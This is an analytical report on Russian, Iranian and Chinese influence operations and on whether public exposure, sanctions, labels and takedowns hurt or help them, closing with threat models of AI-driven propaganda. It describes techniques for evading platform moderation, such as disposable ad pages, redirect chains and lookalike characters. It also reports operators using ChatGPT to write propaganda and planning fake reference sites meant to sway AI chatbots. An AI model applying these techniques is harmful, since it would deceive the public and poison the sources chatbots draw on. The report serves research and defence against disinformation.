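Some operators welcome exposure afterwards because they can show the coverage to their funders. Cambridge Analytica lost its customers within weeks of its scandal, but the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the Doppelganger campaign, was still working for the Kremlin years after newspapers first described its methods. Exposure has hurt operators more when it led platforms to block their advertisements or revealed techniques they still needed. There is hardly any evidence that exposure has persuaded a government to stop its operations.

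### A boast on election night

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2018, somebody contacted several American reporters about a one-page website. The people behind it said they were the Internet Research Agency, claimed to have thousands of accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, and told Americans that US intelligence agencies were "powerless". One of the reporters, whose account appears in KBZK's *A last minute election surprise, claiming to be from Russia* (2018), thought wild claims from an anonymous source were hardly worth reporting.

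Facebook then unintentionally made the claims more credible. On the night before the vote, acting on a tip from the FBI, it announced that it had removed a network possibly linked to the agency. On election night the website published a list of Instagram accounts, and Facebook confirmed that it had already blocked most of them. Facebook had not named the accounts, so whoever ran the site evidently had inside knowledge of the network.

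Facebook later called this tactic "perception hacking", which means making people believe that an operation is large or effective when it is not. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, the company had removed 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six pages, far fewer than thousands. In a 2021 review that USC (2021) quotes, Facebook described the Instagram accounts as recently created and unsophisticated. That slightly understates them, because CNN's reporter found that some had run for more than a year and had tens of thousands of followers. But he saw nothing explicitly about the midterms in the archived posts he could check.

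Whether the agency ran the website is also less certain than the 2021 review implied. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said at the time that the accounts might be connected to the agency but that Facebook was not best placed to say so definitively. Udayavani quotes his warning that trolls "have an incentive" to exaggerate their influence. If the agency was responsible, it called American intelligence powerless at about the time the United States was attacking it. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review of the evidence for a NATO research centre, notes that an American cyberattack took the agency temporarily offline during the same elections.

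Iranian operators tried something similar two years later. According to Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020), they used publicly available voter registration data to email Americans and claimed to have hacked the election. The FBI's director publicly told voters to be sceptical of such claims. Gleicher argued that better defences had made it harder for operators to stay hidden for long, so they exploited the public's expectation of widespread interference. This is plausible, but it also flatters Facebook, since it makes every boast a sign that its defences are working. A simpler explanation is that operators had little to lose by boasting. The website's owners, for example, listed accounts that Facebook had already blocked.

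### How Doppelganger worked and what it achieved

Doppelganger's operators registered web addresses that closely resembled those of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel*, *The Guardian* and other publications, then copied their designs. A typical clone contained a single planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. To attract readers, they bought Facebook advertisements and left comments from fake profiles. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) describes one group of profiles, all named Odette and all supposedly belonging to Netflix employees.

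The operators tried hard to hide. They used most advertising pages only once, sent readers through chains of intermediate addresses, and restricted each story to its target country, so a reader in France could not open a page meant for Germans. These measures did not keep the campaign hidden for long. German journalists described it in August 2022, and EU DisinfoLab published its investigation the following month.

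Very few people seem to have read the cloned sites. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service obtained data from two of the operation's servers, covering May 2023 to July 2024. It counted 7,983 campaigns and 828,842 clicks, or just over 100 clicks per campaign. About 250,000 of the clicks came from Germany, or roughly 550 a day in a country of more than 80 million people. The data exclude the operation's first year and any other servers, but they count clicks rather than people, and one person can click more than once.

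The advertisements reached far more people than the articles did. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, analysed 480 screenshots that the agency's staff had taken of their Facebook advertising accounts, mostly from the summer of 2022. Facebook had displayed the advertisements at least 15.2 million times, for about $48,000, and people had clicked on them 74,000 times, or about once every 200 displays. People who scrolled past still saw a headline or a cartoon. Two days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the operators ran advertisements accusing Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists, and these reached more than 237,000 accounts in France and Germany.

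Doppelganger therefore had a real audience, though a small one for an operation so famous. Nobody has measured whether the advertisements persuaded anyone.

### What the contractor told its client

In August 2024, an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's internal files to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian outlet Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read them and found that the agency had carefully collected its bad press (*Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid*; Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. Other documents contained translated excerpts from Western articles, some with the newspapers' logos redrawn in Russian. In some reports, the staff boasted of their exposure before giving any figures for what they had done. The first sentence of a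 promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentioned the name "Doppelganger", which Western researchers had invented.

The agency also counted fact-checks as evidence of success, using a method that Bouchaud and colleagues describe. Its analysts began with Meta's figure of more than 40 million misleading posts found in Europe in the first half of 2023, but Meta had not published how many came from the agency. To estimate this, they chose one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries and calculated what percentage of that organisation's posts over nine months concerned the agency's material. They concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany, and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

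This calculation could not show what they wanted it to. Fact-checkers are more likely to choose a false story if it belongs to a notorious Russian campaign, so Doppelganger's fame would have raised its share of fact-checks even if nobody had believed its stories. The recommendation is also what one would expect from a contractor, since extending the project to two more countries would presumably require a larger budget.

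Other targets and figures in the leaked files were no better as measures of influence. pdjukes reports in *'Engineering Human Souls'* that one document defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20%, and another set the same target for Marine Le Pen's party in France. As with the agency's target in Israel, the parties could reach 20% without its help. According to the files, the agency's automated accounts also posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, about 280,000 a day. Even if that figure is accurate, it measures only what the agency posted. Rid found the agency's internal record-keeping so shallow that he would not accept its claims of credit as proof that it had done something. The Dark Clark operators exaggerated in their internal reports too.

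### Who gained from the coverage?

Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin, and that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. He thinks exposure used to end "active measures", the Soviet term for covert political operations, but now helps them.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) agree with much of this in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They found that Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact, that countermeasures had not had their intended effects, and that the Social Design Agency had exploited those countermeasures to strengthen its position. Their agreement with Rid is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because they too relied on about 3,000 leaked documents, apparently the same ones.

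The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters when deciding whether to ignore the agency. Rid describes a rather unprofessional company trying to impress its funders. If that were the whole story, Western journalists could do it serious harm by ignoring it. Pamment and Tsurtsumia were assessing the agency's capabilities, and they place it within a long-term, state-sponsored effort that has its own funding, methods and supporting networks. An organisation like that could lose its press coverage and continue with other activities.

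Later events fit their account better. By 2026 the agency had moved well beyond cloned newspapers. A Bloomberg story republished by Jewish World Review cites leaked files that describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, all meant to influence both people and AI chatbots. The Burke Institute appears to have been part of the same shift. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, also identifies Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind the European campaign, so the agency's publicity was not the only thing that kept the campaign going.

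Rid's claim that exposure helps an operation is also stronger than his evidence. The files show that exposure helped a contractor advertise itself, but not that it led more Germans to believe the cloned articles. They are only weak evidence of what the Kremlin thought of the press cuttings, because officials may have known that their supplier was showing off.

At least one kind of exposure, the theft of internal files, alarmed the people behind the operation. After the 2024 leak, Sofiya Zakharova, the Kremlin official who supervised this work, drew up a list of questions for the heads of the operation, and gnidaproject found the list in a later leak. She wanted to know whether Ilya Gambashidze worked for a foreign intelligence service, and how outsiders had so easily taken all of the firm's classified information. Unlike a newspaper article about Doppelganger, which could make the firm look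 dangerous to the West, the theft made it look incompetent to its own client, but the firm kept its contracts.

### Provocations staged for the news

The files leaked in 2026 describe operations that depended on press coverage from the start. One night in September 2025, a small team left severed pig heads with "Macron" written on them outside mosques and Islamic cultural centres around Paris. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) count nine targets in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian opposition figure, gives the number as ten. He published the agency's own report on the operation, which he calls self-congratulatory, and says the organisers had timed the operation to coincide with protests planned for 10 September.

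In another case, vandals in Germany blocked the exhaust pipes of several hundred cars and left stickers reading "Be greener!", so that drivers would blame the Green party. After police arrested several suspects, someone sent Zakharova a news article about the arrests with the comment "they're writing about us". gnidaproject thinks the sender was probably connected to Russian military intelligence.

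An incident like this can reach millions of people through ordinary journalism, without any fake accounts. But a sponsor can want the news to cover an incident without wanting to be exposed. The car vandalism could hurt the Greens only while people thought environmentalists had done it. Once the public suspected Russia, the story became one about Russian sabotage. The message is too short to tell whether the person who sent the article was proud, amused or worried.

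Operation Overload sought attention differently, by sending its fakes directly to newsrooms and fact-checkers. The operators made videos and images that appeared to come from established news organisations, then asked the recipients to check whether the material was genuine, often while posing as concerned members of the public. The research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech described the operation in June 2024. EU DisinfoLab treats it as a continuation of another operation, Matriochka, and warns that its operational ties to Doppelganger are still unresolved.

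The requests fit at least three possible motives. The operators may have wanted to keep journalists busy, since checking dozens of fakes takes time away from other work. They may have wanted the fakes debunked, since a published debunking can show a fake to many more people than their own accounts could. Or they may have hoped that a careless editor would publish the material as real.

Operators pay attention to debunkings. Reports on Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories about politicians, gave special attention to debunkings and how many people they had reached, according to gnidaproject. But a debunking can correct a false claim without exposing the people behind it, so an operator could want many fact-checks and still prefer that none of them mention Russia.

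The evidence shows that some operators make use of publicity, but not that they set out to get caught. The Social Design Agency paid for disposable pages and chains of intermediate addresses, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to be caught. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, its monitoring team likely also served to warn other staff when researchers had discovered a technique. The agency probably tried to keep its advertisements running for as long as possible and, when journalists uncovered them, put the articles in its next report.

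### Secondary Infektion goes quiet

Exposure may have worked best against Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran for at least six years. Its operators planted forged documents and false stories on blogs and forums, usually from accounts they used once and abandoned. Facebook traced the operation to Russia in May 2019, and researchers at the Atlantic Council described it in detail the next month. Graphika's *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* records steep drops in output in July 2019 and January 2020, and suggests that repeated exposure "may have triggered" them. Some of the later stories never appeared in English.

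This operation was probably especially vulnerable to exposure because its operators kept using the same combinations of websites and the same sort of forgery, and kept making the same mistakes in English. Once researchers had published the pattern, others could recognise new stories quickly, and at least five organisations did so between November 2019 and April 2020. The operators also seem to have cared more about secrecy than about attracting readers. Graphika saw little sign that anybody was pressing them for viral posts, so they presumably had less to gain from press coverage than a contractor trying to impress a client.

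Output might have fallen less than Graphika measured, though, because Graphika counted only material that matched the operation's known habits. If the operators had read the research and changed those habits, Graphika would not have counted their new work.

The amount the operation posted is also a poor guide to its influence. Most of its stories had failed completely, and forum users often mocked them as the work of Russian trolls. Its one notable success came after its exposure, when the operators were posting less. In late 2019, accounts linked to the operation circulated genuine documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, and the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, used them in his general election campaign.

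No one has confirmed which organisation was behind Secondary Infektion, so no government could sanction it or charge its staff. Punishment therefore does not explain why the operation went quiet.

### Doppelganger carries on

Investigators and governments did far more to Doppelganger. They named the companies and their managers, froze assets and took over web addresses.

| Date | Action | What happened afterwards |
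|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Researchers and Meta exposed the campaign | The operators kept buying advertisements through disposable pages |
| July 2023 | The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency and its partner, Struktura | Meta sold the campaign an estimated $331,000 of advertising in the EU over the next 15 months |
| October 2023 | France won control of the address of a fake Foreign Ministry site | Researchers found clones of further media outlets in 2024 |
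| March 2024 | The United States sanctioned both companies | Two advertisements in early April reached about 20,000 French users |
| September 2024 | The US Justice Department moved against many of the fake sites | The campaign was still addressing German readers |
| July 2025 | The United States sanctioned Aeza, which had hosted some of the sites | Researchers still described the campaign as active in May 2026 |

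The dates come mostly from EU DisinfoLab, and the advertising figures from Bouchaud and colleagues. The German research centre CeMAS (2024) reported that the campaign was still in place even though others had repeatedly disclosed its methods. The most recent evidence in the table comes from DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026).

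Sanctions seem to have made very little difference to the advertising. Estimated spending rose from about $78,000 in the last three months of 2023 to about $130,000 between April and July 2024. These estimates are rough because they assume that prices had not changed since 2022 and cover only advertisements that researchers found in four countries. But the basic finding doesn't depend on them. Bouchaud and colleagues matched cartoons from the leaked files to advertisements that Meta had approved days after the agency's artists drew them, and some of those advertisements ran after both the EU and the United States had imposed sanctions.

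Part of the problem was enforcement. Sanctions forbid companies to do business with the agency, but they work only if those companies know who their customer is. The operators bought ads under invented names, and Meta accepted declarations that gave the advertiser's name as a single full stop or the word "Fake". According to Colley, EU DisinfoLab found in 2026 that the agency still had access to services from companies in Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland.

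Two years of publicity and two sets of sanctions were not enough to stop the campaign. It might have grown much larger without them, but nobody can know whether it would have.

### Removing, labelling, naming and punishing

Meta's enforcement troubled the agency more than the sanctions did. In minutes from June 2024, staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, although they still knew of loopholes in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed how much politics they could slip into harmless posts, and one said that "our content is cats". They also began replacing letters with similar-looking symbols to get past automated filters, and using pictures without links. Each of these changes made the propaganda harder to detect but also weaker, because a faint political message in a harmless post is less likely to sway a voter than a fake *Spiegel* article.

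Operators can usually rebuild what platforms remove, and they plan for removals. Colley describes the usual result with a borrowed phrase, "slowdowns rather than shutdowns", and cites research that found many of Doppelganger's cloned sites were basic and unfinished, perhaps because their makers expected to lose them. Storm-1516 set up about 100 fake news sites before Germany's 2025 election, and gnidaproject and others exposed them. The operators built at least 175 for Moldova's parliamentary election later that year.

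A slowdown can still be valuable when the operation has a deadline. If a platform removes a network a week before an election and its operators need a month to rebuild, the removal keeps the network offline through the vote. A delay is worth much less against a campaign such as Doppelganger, which had years to wear down support for Ukraine. Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024) question whether the response to Doppelganger has been cost-effective, given the expertise, time and money that researchers and officials have put into it. A disposable page takes its operators very little effort, whereas an investigator may need days to trace it.

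Labels leave the material in place and tell viewers who is behind it. Nassetta and Gross (2020) tested labels on YouTube videos from the Russian state channel RT and found that the labels reduced the effect of misleading election coverage, but only if they were prominent enough for viewers to notice. The experiment on labelled memes described earlier also suggests that labels can work. Colley's review concludes more cautiously that telling people about a foreign source may reduce the spread of its material.

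Labels suit RT better than Doppelganger, because RT publishes under its own name and a platform can label everything it posts. A platform can't label Doppelganger's cloned newspapers until it discovers they are fake, and by then it might as well remove them. Labels don't directly affect the operator, though they may make the work less rewarding.

Bans can cut such an outlet's audience much more sharply. When the EU banned RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines fell by 100%, visits from social media by 70%, and total worldwide traffic by 18%, according to Colley. RT later regained some of its audience through mirror sites and borrowed YouTube channels. Bans are harder to use against covert operations, though, because a government can ban only what it can identify.

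Naming the sponsor achieves little by itself. Doppelganger's operators continued after Meta, France and the United States had all identified the companies involved, whereas Secondary Infektion faded without anyone naming its operators. These are only two cases, but they suggest that describing an operation's methods may damage it more than announcing who ran it. A name matters mainly because governments need one to impose sanctions or bring charges.

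Prosecution works best against people within the authorities' reach. In 2024, American prosecutors charged two RT employees over a scheme that had paid about $10 million to Tenet Media, an American company that published political videos. The company shut down, and YouTube closed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. But the RT employees, like the Russians whom Robert Mueller charged after 2016, had little to fear as long as they stayed out of countries that would arrest them. Similarly, in the German vandalism case, police arrested people in Germany but not the planners, who exchanged messages about it.

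A US citizen can also put himself beyond the reach of American courts. John Mark Dougan moved to Russia and became one of the main figures in Storm-1516. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the files confirm that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed him. It is too early to know whether the leak will hamper his work.

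Nobody yet knows whether any of these measures deters governments by convincing them in advance that an operation isn't worth running. Colley found hardly any research on the question. It is difficult to study partly because when a government decides against an operation, outsiders seldom learn that it considered one, let alone why it held back.

### When publicity helps an operator

Publicity is most useful to an operator whose client can't measure results. The Kremlin, like other clients, had trouble checking what it had bought, but it could see that *Le Monde* and the FBI were worried. A client who can measure results, such as a shop owner who counts sales, would have less use for press coverage. Publicity also helps operators who have nothing left to protect, like the people who listed their blocked accounts in 2018, and operators who can't otherwise affect an election but want voters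 to doubt it.

Exposure hurts an operator more when he still needs what it reveals. Secondary Infektion relied on a recognisable method, Tenet Media on an American company with a bank account, and the Social Design Agency on Facebook's willingness to sell it advertising. Timing also matters, because a network that platforms find before it has an audience gives its operator little to boast about unless reporters make it important.

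Careful wording can reduce this benefit but probably not remove it. An article reporting that Doppelganger got only a hundred or so clicks per campaign would make the agency look ineffective to a client who read all of it. But the agency translated excerpts and could leave out the click figure. Its analysts also counted fact-checks, so a calm debunking raised their score as much as an alarmed one.

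Investigators can make exposure less useful to operators as proof of success by publishing technical details with little narrative. By August 2024, Meta had used the code-sharing site GitHub to release more than 6,000 indicators of Doppelganger's activity, nearly all of them addresses that redirected readers to the fake sites. The operators would have found it hard to impress the Kremlin with this list, but other companies could use it to block the campaign.

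## How are accusations of foreign influence used against genuine opinion?

Covert operators usually imitate opinions that real people already hold, so exposing an operation can give those people's opponents an excuse to call them foreign or fake. In 2026, American politicians and investors made this accusation against opponents of data centres, although the Chinese network that OpenAI found in that debate had almost no audience.

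Accusations that a cause is foreign often start from a true finding that foreign accounts promoted it. Operators who want an audience pick causes that are already popular and copy their slogans. When investigators expose the accounts, the cause's opponents conclude that the cause itself is foreign. This doesn't follow, because the presence of imitators doesn't show how many genuine supporters there are. But the accusation is hard to rebut. A campaigner can publish her group's finances, but she can't prove that no foreign account influenced her neighbours, and her denial proves little because a real agent would also deny the charge.

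### Opposition to data centres

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Posing as Americans, they used ChatGPT to create comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X with links to genuine news stories.

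The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to depict President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI also connected this cluster to fake X accounts that targeted the company by falsely claiming that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

OpenAI placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale. It did not rate the data-centre campaign, but found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. According to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs the operators had managed to interfere in it.

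Accusations of foreign influence were already common by then. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said the opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and blamed some of it on foreign money. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor behind a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies, of working for the Chinese government.

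Both denied it, and the available records support them. Michigan Public reported that the Alliance's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years of the past decade. O'Leary had alleged a fund of millions or even hundreds of millions of dollars. His firm referred reporters to a website about the groups' finances. Halper found in *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* that, of the foreign-linked donations listed on the site, those that could have supported the campaign totaled tens of thousands of dollars.

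The accusation doesn't seem to have helped O'Leary much. The Alliance made a fundraising video mocking it, and he later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size. The accusation also offended people on his side of politics. Kyle Schmidt, who had voted for Trump three times and was organising against a Google data centre near Tulsa, called such claims "gaslighting 101". His group's only large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which had given $15,000.

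Foreign involvement went beyond the accounts that OpenAI found. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, that repeatedly criticised data centres. It had 44,000 followers, a much larger potential audience than the Chinese network had. But the page's location doesn't show that a government controls it, and its owner may simply have wanted clicks. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that activist groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party helped, alongside many angry residents, to block data centres in one or two places, but he considers the overall foreign effect negligible.

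The polls make that judgement plausible. Masley cites surveys by the news outlet Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby, but 71% opposed it by the following May. Residents had their own reasons to object, including noise, water use and the cost of electricity.

### X announces a bot farm

On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. Walker (2026) covered the announcement for Axios under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, but stressed that the domestic opposition was real.

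Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag he had seen in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. OpenAI had listed the hashtag, #capacityauction, in June, so X was probably announcing the same operation again. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, about 35,000 for each post Linvill found.

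Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. That is slightly too strong, because he counted reactions rather than views and searched for only one hashtag. But the timing suggests that the posts had little to do with public opinion. A University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Walker found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between February or March and early August, after the posts had stopped.

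X's choice of what to announce also deserves some suspicion. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta calls this the company's first public takedown in years. X highlighted one in every thousand of the accounts it had found, and those accounts had criticised an industry in which its owner, Elon Musk, has a large financial stake.

The Chinese accounts had also shared an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Because of the announcement, its publisher had to explain that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for the promotion, according to the Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*.

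### Should OpenAI have kept quiet?

OpenAI also has a stake in this debate, because it needs data centres to train and run its models. In its report, it called them a foundation of American technological leadership, which is an argument for building them but is irrelevant to who ran the fake accounts. Gadget Review's *China Used ChatGPT to Stoke US Data Center Backlash, But Nobody Listened* argues that the company has an incentive to portray local opposition as foreign interference.

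In this case, OpenAI didn't use the accusation against genuine opinion. It said that the operators were exploiting existing concerns and that the news stories they shared were legitimate. Nimmo's remark contradicted the claim that the opposition wasn't organic, even though that claim suited his employer.

OpenAI argued that the campaign mattered because it revealed what the operators wanted and which messages they were testing, and that publishing the findings would help companies, governments and the public recognise later attempts. It also cited a 2022 precedent, in which a pro-Chinese network attacked Lynas, an Australian company planning a rare-earths plant in Texas, and then two other companies with projects in North America. This is a reasonable case for publishing, because an operation with no audience can still provide an early warning, and other companies can't look for accounts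 they haven't heard about.

The risk is that people will remember only that the Chinese were involved. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) predicted that such reports would fuel the story of foreign interference regardless of their conclusions. It is hard to tell how far OpenAI's report did so. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers on 4 June for a briefing on foreign propaganda. According to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department the following week to investigate. He could have been responding to the earlier claims.

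OpenAI would also have misled people by staying silent. By June, a cabinet secretary was blaming foreigners for the opposition, and the public had almost no evidence to judge his claim by. OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese operation existed and had achieved very little. If the company had withheld this and a journalist had found out later, people could reasonably have wondered what else it was hiding.

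Investigators have more reason to stay silent when nobody is making the accusation yet and the operation has no audience. They could then pass the accounts to platforms and mention the case later in a routine summary. X had less reason to make its August announcement, which probably repeated an old case and omitted how few people had seen the posts. Still, X included screenshots that Linvill could check, whereas Burgum had provided no such evidence.

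### The Yandex rumour

People can make accusations of foreign influence without any newly exposed operation, as long as the public knows that such operations exist. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts supporting Germany's AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had stopped posting, implying that Russians had been running them. Six of the most popular posts drew a total of 6.3 million views, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

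The main evidence was a chart from the internet company Cloudflare showing automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. The fall was real, but most of the traffic came from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine. Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that people confused two meanings of "bot", a program that visits websites and a fake account that imitates a person. He also blames wishful thinking. One popular version put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, although the chart contained no data about the party.

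Graphika tested the claims against political communities it was already tracking. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The communities' Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the rumour had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

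Two other groups looked for changes in Russian activity itself. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked networks kept their usual weekly rhythm after the drone strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). A later Ukrainian study found that pro-Kremlin messages on three of five topics declined on two of the days in question (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). The strikes may therefore have disrupted some Russian propaganda, but this wouldn't mean that AfD or Reform UK supporters were fake.

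Graphika's test shows that the supposed mass silence didn't happen, but it can't rule out Russian accounts in those communities, because Russian operators may not depend on Yandex. More than ten million Germans voted for the AfD in February 2025, so there is little need to invoke bots to explain why people defend the party online.

The rumour nevertheless reached politicians. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which AfD-related activity fell by 56%. The chart gave no source or platform, and he said the figures would be telling "if confirmed", but the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim the next day. Allnutt reports in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* that President Zelensky also said the strikes had reduced the number of pro-Kremlin bots. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukrainian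 drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

### Fake Russian support in Alabama

In December 2017, the Democrat Doug Jones narrowly beat the Republican Roy Moore, by about 22,000 votes, in a special election for the US Senate in Alabama. During the campaign, reporters had noticed that many accounts with Russian-language profiles had started following Moore on Twitter. Opponents of Moore claimed to have invented these foreign supporters themselves.

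A year later, *The New York Times* obtained an internal report by a group that had secretly worked against Moore. The group claimed to have run a "false flag" operation to make it look as if a Russian bot network was promoting him. One participant, Jonathon Morgan, ran New Knowledge, a company that had just analysed the Internet Research Agency's posts for the Senate. Morgan described the project as a small experiment and disputed the claim about the bots. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, apologised for helping to fund the group behind it and said he had not known what it was doing.

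The project had a budget of about $100,000 and was probably too small to affect the result. It isn't certain that the group created the Russian-looking followers, but its boast shows that it thought apparent Russian support would hurt a candidate, which was reasonable a year after the 2016 election. About 650,000 real people voted for Moore, regardless of who bought his followers.

Jones later faced an accusation of foreign influence against a cause he supported. In his 2026 campaign for governor, he proposed a one-year moratorium on data centres. His Republican opponent, Tommy Tuberville, told a business conference that "we're getting a lot of negative propaganda from China", as Alabama Daily News (2026) reported.

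### Does calling a true story fake work?

Politicians can also use the public's knowledge of fakes to escape blame for something they really did. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults.

Participants read reports or watched video of real scandals involving politicians. The researchers then showed some of them an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One kind of response emphasised how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Other participants saw an apology or no response.

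Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of different parties, and by more than apologising or staying silent would have. But the claims worked mainly against written reports and were largely ineffective against video. Dismissing a true story in this way also didn't reduce people's trust in the media generally.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about accusations of foreign influence. Burgum and O'Leary were not denying a scandal, and many people who heard them would have known somebody who opposed a data centre. Their attempt to rally supporters against an enemy is similar to what the experiments tested, but it should work less well when the supporters include people like Schmidt. The result for video may also help explain why O'Leary's accusation did so little for him, since a crowd at a council meeting is harder to dismiss than a few hundred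 anonymous posts. That advantage could shrink as AI-made video improves, because the researchers ran their experiments before convincing fakes became cheap.

### What careful attribution needs

Investigators need evidence of control before they accuse a foreign sponsor of backing a cause. Shared slogans, which operators copy on purpose, aren't enough, and neither is a foreign location. OpenAI could match the data-centre posts on X to its users' requests, but it had weaker evidence about who employed those users. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, it relied partly on terms typical of China's public security system and said it could not identify the institution involved.

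The investigator should also state the operation's share of the debate, like the 0.3% figure for the deceptive networks of 2020. X's figure of 200 accounts out of 200,000 is the data-centre accounts' share of the bot farm, not of the debate. Nobody seems to have published the network's share of what Americans saw about data centres, but X could at least have given the number of posts and their dates.

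It also helps to distinguish the imitators from the people they imitated, by name where necessary. If X had said it knew of no link between the fake accounts and the Southern Maryland Chronicle, the publisher might not have had to defend himself. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, made this distinction in a post quoted by Halper. He called Chinese propaganda against data centres a real problem, but said China wasn't why the centres were unpopular.

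## Should threat models of AI propaganda start from persuasion or from exposure?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and how badly, so that defenders can decide what to guard against. A threat model of AI propaganda should include both persuasion and exposure, because each matters for a different decision. To decide which operations to try hardest to stop, defenders mainly need to estimate how many people each one could reach and persuade. To decide whether and how to announce an operation they have found, they need to predict how people will react to the news.

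### Three positions

Some people start from persuasion and argue that past operations are a poor guide to what better AI will achieve. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) about the Chinese company GoLaxy attributed the danger to the stealth, scale and rapid improvement of the new methods. On this view, the Iranian tweets that nobody shared show only what weak tools could do.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) makes a more careful argument of this kind. It draws on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts, held more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The paper argues that influence operations at the time had limited resources, often produced unconvincing messages, and were caught quickly, and that language models might loosen all three limits.

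Others start from exposure and the reaction to it, because they think fear of propaganda may do more harm than the propaganda does. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, come close to this position. They reviewed the 2024 elections and found that AI played a small part. According to Meta, for example, AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. Simon and Altay warn that exaggerated claims could lower trust in elections, lead governments to restrict legitimate speech, and distract people from older threats such as voter suppression. But they expect these effects to be small too, and accept that underreacting to AI might do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

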